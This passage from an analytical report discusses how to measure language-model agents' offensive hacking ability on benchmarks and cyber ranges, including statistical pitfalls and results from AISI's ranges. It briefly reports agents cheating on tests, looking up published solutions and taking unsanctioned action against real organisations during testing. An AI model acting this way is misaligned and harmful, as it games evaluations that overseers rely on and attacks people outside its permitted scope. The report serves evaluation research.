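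The extra targets have to differ in the respect that the claim covers. A generator can produce 1,000 machines with carelessly stored passwords, but for a claim about new vulnerability families they count as one family. Reading tests that ask several questions about each passage have the same problem, and Miller found that allowing for such groups could triple the standard error. For attack agents, the group might be a vulnerability family, an application or a network, depending on the change under test.

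The generalisation gap is more uncertain than either of the scores behind it. If the seen and unseen targets are unrelated, the gap's standard error is

√(SE(seen)² + SE(unseen)²),

so two scores with standard errors of 5 points each give a gap with one of about 7. Testers can do better when each unseen target is an altered copy of a seen one, as in a renaming test. They can then subtract the two scores for each pair and calculate the uncertainty from the differences, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. Miller recommends the same method for comparing two models on the same questions. When the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, as in one of his examples, his formula halves the variance of the difference.

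For comparing more than two agents, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) proposes a mixed-effects model, which estimates the differences between agents and the variation between groups of questions together. The model's simple form assumes that questions are equally similar within every group. This may not hold for security tests, where one group might contain nearly identical machines and another a wide variety.

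### The mix of targets

A headline score also depends on how many targets of each kind the designers included. PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in all its runs on familiar weaknesses, and in 20% on the withheld one. If q is the share of targets that are as difficult for it as the Docker scenario, its expected score is

(1 − q) + 0.2q.

With one such target in 12, the formula gives the published 93.3%. For the same agent, it gives 60% if half of the targets are of that kind.

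The mix can also change which agent ranks first. Gemma 4 31B, the larger general model in the same study, scored 80.8% overall. It solved the Docker scenario every time, so it succeeded in about 79% of its runs on the other 11 scenarios. The table shows both agents' recalculated scores for other mixes.

| Share of Docker-type targets | PrivEsc-LLM | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 79% |
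| 1 in 12 (the benchmark) | 93% | 81% |
| 1 in 5 | 84% | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 60% | 90% |
| All | 20% | 100% |

PrivEsc-LLM loses its lead once Docker-type targets make up slightly more than a fifth of the test. These figures come from ten runs of one scenario, so they illustrate the effect and are not a forecast. PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in two of the ten runs, which gives a Wilson interval of 6% to 51%. Even if it scored 100% on familiar weaknesses, its score on an evenly divided test could therefore be anywhere from about 53% to 76%.

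That interval also covers only the Docker scenario. Estimating how much the agent's success would vary from one new family to another requires withholding several families, because a single one gives no information about that variation.

Publishing a separate score for each kind of target avoids having to choose one mix of targets for everyone. A company can then weight the scores by the weaknesses it expects in its own systems. Some targets should have no weakness, to test whether the agent stops or falsely reports success. The PrivEsc-LLM benchmark could not test this, as its developers acknowledge, because every machine in it was vulnerable.

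### Partial credit

When agents rarely finish an attack, success rates don't show whether they failed immediately or at the last step. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had this problem with DeepRed, a benchmark of ten practice machines. In preliminary tests, no agent took full control of any machine, so the researchers divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining initial access, and scored agents on the share they passed.

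The study tested ten models, chosen partly for their low price, running each one three times on every machine. The best, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, passed an average of 35% of the checkpoints, and the weakest passed 5%. A simple success rate might not have shown these differences at all.

Checking the logs by hand took people up to an hour per run even after practice, so the researchers automated it. One language model summarised each log, and another compared the summary with the list of checkpoints. To test the automated marking, four human raters marked 60 logs, with two raters per log. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.78, and the best pair of models reached 0.72 against the humans.

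The results depended heavily on the choice of models. All four judges did worse than chance when given summaries by Grok 4.1 Fast, probably because the summaries lost or distorted the technical evidence. The 0.72 may be slightly too high, since it was the best of 12 combinations compared on the same 60 logs.

For a test of lock-in, partial credit is most useful when it shows where seen and unseen runs begin to differ. In its failed Docker runs, for example, PrivEsc-LLM found the relevant permission and usually took over a container, but not the host. Suppose those three steps were equally weighted checkpoints and all eight failed runs passed the first two. The average score would then be

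(2 × 1 + 8 × 2/3) / 10 ≈ 73%.

Results for each checkpoint would show that discovery worked but the final step didn't. The 73% average would hide that eight of ten attacks failed. Partial credit should therefore appear beside the success rate and never replace it.

The checkpoints can also favour one way of attacking. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took theirs from published solutions, and say that a challenge with several routes would need a separate list for each. Their checkpoints describe results, such as gaining access, and do not require a particular tool. Happe and Cito recommend this approach because a list of expected commands can penalise an agent for using a newer tool. They also warn that an optional mode in Cybench guides the agent towards the solution through questions about intermediate steps.

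A published solution may also be in a model's training data. Testers who need unseen targets can solve a new challenge themselves, write the checkpoints from their own notes, and keep the notes and checkpoints private until the test is over.

### Comparing actions step by step

Checkpoints record what an agent achieved, while its actions can show how its behaviour changed on an unfamiliar target. Lukáš and colleagues compare the types of action an agent takes at each step on seen and unseen networks. For action type a at step t, they calculate

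P(a | t) is the fraction of runs still active at step t that take an action of type a at that step.

Comparing what an agent is doing at each step on seen and unseen networks can help show whether it has lost its plan altogether or stalled at one stage. Suppose that by step 15, half of the active runs on a seen network are exploiting services, while 60% of those on the unseen network are still scanning. That would suggest the agent is stuck in the opening stage of its attack. If the proportions match until the agent has to find the valuable data, the trouble probably starts there.

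The comparison becomes less reliable at later steps because successful runs drop out. If 95 of 100 runs on the seen network have succeeded by step 30, the remaining five are unusual failures, and comparing them with 90 active runs on the unseen network makes little sense. Lukáš and colleagues plot the number of active runs alongside the proportions, which at least lets readers see the problem. Testers could also keep all 100 runs in the calculation and count "finished" as one more type of action.

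Action types don't show what the agent is acting on. After a network is renumbered, an agent might scan, exploit and search in the usual order but choose the wrong machine each time. Its pattern of action types would look normal even though its win rate had fallen to zero. Recording each machine's role, such as "database server", along with the action would reveal this mistake.

Action records can also reveal a shortcut before it lowers the score, such as the early guessing that the bonus for using few rounds encouraged in some versions of PrivEsc-LLM. If an agent starts with the same actions on every machine, regardless of the machine's weakness, a developer has reason to suspect lock-in even if the agent is still succeeding.

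### What published evaluations do

Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers, published between 2023 and May 2025, that tested language-model agents on offensive security tasks. Two of the papers shared a set of tasks, which leaves 18 evaluations, several of them by the reviewers themselves. The table shows how many evaluations followed each practice. The counts for runs and limits come from the details the review lists for each evaluation.

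| Practice | Evaluations, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Reported a success rate | 18 |
| Reported at least five runs | 10 |
| Stated a limit on steps or time | 9 |
| Compared the agent with an earlier language-model agent | 7 |
| Tracked intermediate steps | 6 |

Four of the evaluations did not report how many runs they used, and four used between one and three. Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs and a step limit of at least 32. They base both figures on averages from the papers they reviewed, not on a calculation of how many runs a reliable result needs.

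To reduce contamination, several of the papers used only vulnerabilities published after the model's training cutoff. Happe and Cito point out that this excludes older weaknesses, which remain common in company networks. In their survey, they didn't count how many developers kept a separate set of tasks for tuning or withheld a whole vulnerability family. Those steps matter most for detecting lock-in, so we can't tell from the survey how often published results would reveal it.

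Most evaluations in the survey were small, with a median of 15 tasks. If each task were run five times and success rates varied across tasks as in Miller's example, a score would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. An evaluation comparing 15 seen targets with 15 unrelated unseen ones would then need a gap of about 24 points to rule out chance at the usual 95% level.

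## Do results on practice ranges predict results on other systems?

Developers of leading general-purpose models don't train them on one known range, so these models have no obvious reason to overfit to one. In 2026, several groups tested them on practice ranges much larger than a single CTF challenge. The models tend to rank similarly across tests, but a model's success rate on one range poorly predicts its success rate on another.

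### The same agent on three platforms

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used one harness on three platforms. PRO Labs are commercial practice networks from Hack The Box, and MHBench is a free collection of networks made of virtual machines. CYBER RANGES is a company that builds exercises for governments and armed forces, and its two scenarios were not public. The agent started with an entry point but no network map or passwords. The table shows the best verified results.

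| Network | Model | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO Labs: P.O.O., 2 machines | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 5 flags | 77 minutes |
| PRO Labs: Dante, 15 machines | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 of 27 flags | 8 hours |
| MHBench: eight networks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 of 164 flags | 1 hour each |
| CYBER RANGES: one company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines | 4 hours |
| CYBER RANGES: two organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 machines (15 in the original plan) | About 48 hours over several sessions |

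Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise these results as a success rate of 41% to 100%. The 41% is an average over MHBench, where the agent captured every flag on four small and medium networks but only 8 of 25 on one of the larger ones. Results also depended on the model: Claude Opus 4.5 captured every flag on P.O.O. but never more than 8 of 27 on Dante, while a smaller model, alias2-mini, captured one flag on Dante and none on MHBench.

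Part of the spread comes from how the researchers ran and scored the tests. They counted flags on two platforms and machines on the third, and an hour on MHBench may have been too short for a network of 30 machines.

The CYBER RANGES results are the best evidence here of transferable skill, because the agent can't have memorised solutions to unpublished scenarios. On Dante, one team of agents reached 19 flags partly by looking up published solutions, and the researchers accepted only 14. But the agent on CYBER RANGES gained almost all its access through default, reused or carelessly stored passwords. It exploited this one weakness on two very different networks, so the results give less reason to expect success on a network with good passwords.

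### What happens when the range has a defender

Most ranges are static, meaning nothing on them reacts to the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added defending agents, also based on language models, to four of their networks. On CYBER RANGES, the defender had a map, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6, while the defender used either the same model or alias2-mini.

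| Network | Machines under the defender's control | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | One | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| MHBench, 6 machines | All | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| MHBench, 30 machines | One, in three different places | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 18 to 20 of 30 |
| MHBench, 30 machines | All | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
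| CYBER RANGES, one company | All | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| CYBER RANGES, two organisations | All | 16 machines | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The paper's headline claim is that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but several results in its table are higher. With a defender on a single machine, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags. With alias2-mini defending the company network, the attacker still took 11 machines, the same number as without a defender. The 55% appears to be 6 machines divided by the 11 the attacker took without a defender.

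Even that drop from 11 machines to 6 is uncertain, because the 11 comes from the better of two undefended sessions. In the other, several workstations crashed and the attacker also took 6 machines. The defender more clearly slowed the attack, which took about 12 hours instead of 4.

The zeros on MHBench occurred because the defenders blocked so many connections that every server became unreachable. A company that did this to its own web server would cut off its customers, but MHBench has no customers, so the blocking had no downside for the defenders.

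The drop from 16 machines to none on the two-organisation network compares sessions of very different lengths. Without a defender, the attacker took 3 machines in its first session, which lasted about four hours, and reached 16 in a later 22-hour session. The two defended sessions lasted seven hours and under five hours, although the researchers ended them because the attacker had stopped making progress. In the shorter one, alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine and monitored the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit that result mainly to protections already in the scenario, such as strong passwords. The attacker had faced the same protections without a defender, so the fair comparison for the shorter session is 3 machines against none.

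These results make it likely that an active defender helps, but they don't show by how much. Most of the defended set-ups had only one session with each defender. The attack agents also set off many alerts despite instructions to be stealthy, so a quieter attacker might do better against the same defence.

### Ranges with irrelevant machines

On a real network, most machines offer no way in, and an attacker has to find the few that do. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this in eight ranges with 156 machines in total, of which 43 lie on an attack path and 113 are decoys. Some ranges also have antivirus software, honeypots (fake services that expose an intruder), or an automated defender. A separate part of the benchmark covers 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications.

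Six models made three attempts at each task. The table gives their average success rates when they received only a starting address.

| Model | Web applications | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

Apart from one tie, the models ranked in the same order on the web applications and the ranges. The web results alone would have been enough to guess which model would do best on the ranges, but not how well it would do. GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by less than 2 points on web applications and by 17 on the ranges. The 17-point gap is less certain because Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 attempts, which the researchers left out of its score.

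The best agents took over nearly the whole network on some ranges and got no further than the entry point on others, so GPT-5.5's average of 31.7% doesn't describe a typical range. Results also varied between attempts on the same target. GPT-5.5 found 31 web vulnerabilities over three attempts, 17 of them more than once. Its average rate corresponds to 53 finds in total, so it found 14 vulnerabilities once, 12 twice and 5 in all three attempts.

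Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness and overlooked passwords and other useful information on machines they had already taken over. To see how much the lack of information limited the agents, the researchers gave them hints. When GPT-5.5 received details of the weaknesses on each range, its success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. In the web applications, hints about which pages were vulnerable and to what type of attack raised its success rate from 16.1% to 33.0%. Missing information therefore explains some of the failures, but GPT-5.5 still failed more than half of the tasks with the hints.

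Because the hints also give the agent some information about how to attack, they don't isolate the effect of the decoys. All eight ranges contain decoys, so the study can't show how much better the agents would have done without them.

### Forty services at once

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem by running 40 vulnerable web services in one environment. The agent had to discover the services and work out which attack might succeed on each. The services came from six sources, including NYU CTF Bench and several public competitions.

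The six models recovered between 5 and 11 of the 40 flags. Gemini 3 Pro found the most, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 8. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted no wrong flags. The paper's text also reports no wrong flags for Claude Opus 4.5, but its results table shows one out of eight.

Choosing the wrong targets probably contributed little to these low scores. The harness queued every service it discovered and gave each its own budget, and four of the six models worked through all 40 services. An attacker with a single budget for the whole network would face a harder choice of targets. The main results also don't include runs of the same models on each service alone, so they don't show whether having 40 services together made the task harder.

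### The UK government's ranges

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten.

In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and on Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. At the end of the year it published results for a third range, Zero Energy.

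| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in a later report |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
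| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The difference between 6 and 3 completions, out of ten attempts each, could easily be due to chance. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports GPT-5.5's first result on The Last Ones and its failure on Cooling Tower.

In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI wrote that The Last Ones and Cooling Tower differ from defended networks because they "lack security features that are often present", such as active defenders and defensive tools. The ranges also don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Both ranges also begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they don't test whether a model can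 break in.

A good score on separate tasks doesn't guarantee a good score on a range. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's set of 70 short security tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, on the range The Last Ones. A completed task also may not show the intended skill, because the agent may have cheated. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability.

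### A hardened range with no planted route

AISI built Zero Energy to address some of these differences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional research company, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. The designers did not plant an attack route. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

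GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of results on one range failing to predict results on another. In the comparison reported by The Decoder, it had the best result of any model on The Last Ones but never completed Zero Energy. According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), AISI said that more time, more computing power or a different set-up might change this.

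The two Astra models provide the strongest evidence that a general-purpose model can handle an unfamiliar network. They completed every run that an infrastructure fault didn't interrupt. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have tuned them on it. The range had no planted route, so the agents could not succeed just by finding the path a designer had in mind. They formed and tested ideas about the protected services and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

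But all 23 successes were on one network. Under the interval formula given earlier, 12 successes out of 12 rule out only a true success rate below about 76% on Zero Energy, and set no such limit for other networks. A configuration mistake also gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended. The range had no security team watching for attacks, and no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

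The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the range's design. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result neither proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation nor shows that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK companies unaided, though this is an expert's judgement rather than a measured rate.

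### Evidence from live systems

Lin and colleagues' test on a university network is more direct evidence. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten human professionals in that test, which shows that an agent can be useful on a large live network. To learn whether a practice range would have predicted this result, researchers would also need ARTEMIS's score on a range when running the same model.

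AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had reached real organisations, and AISI reported unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine tests. These cases show that some attacks carry over to live systems. They can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody has a full count of the attempts that failed or went unnoticed, and the targets were not chosen to be representative.

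### Which differences have researchers measured?

Researchers have isolated the effects of only a few of the differences between a range and a live system.

| Difference | Changed on its own? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An automated defender | Yes, on four networks | Usually helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain |
| Less information about the weaknesses | Yes, on eight ranges and 15 applications | Lowers GPT-5.5's success by about 15 to 17 points |
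| Real software instead of a simulator | Yes, in the small tests described earlier | Some trained agents stop working |
| Stronger security settings | No | Zero Energy also differs from The Last Ones in its layout and goal |
| Irrelevant machines | No | Agents waste steps on them, but the cost in success rate is unknown |
| A human security team | No | Assumed to make attacks harder |
| Ordinary users and traffic | No | Effect unknown |
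| Cloud services and old systems | No | Effect unknown |

It is reasonable to assume that a security team would make a live system harder to attack, but the features in the last two rows could make it easier. Ordinary traffic could hide an attacker's activity, users make mistakes, and a forgotten server may be the easiest way in. A range without these features could therefore understate what an agent would achieve on a live network.
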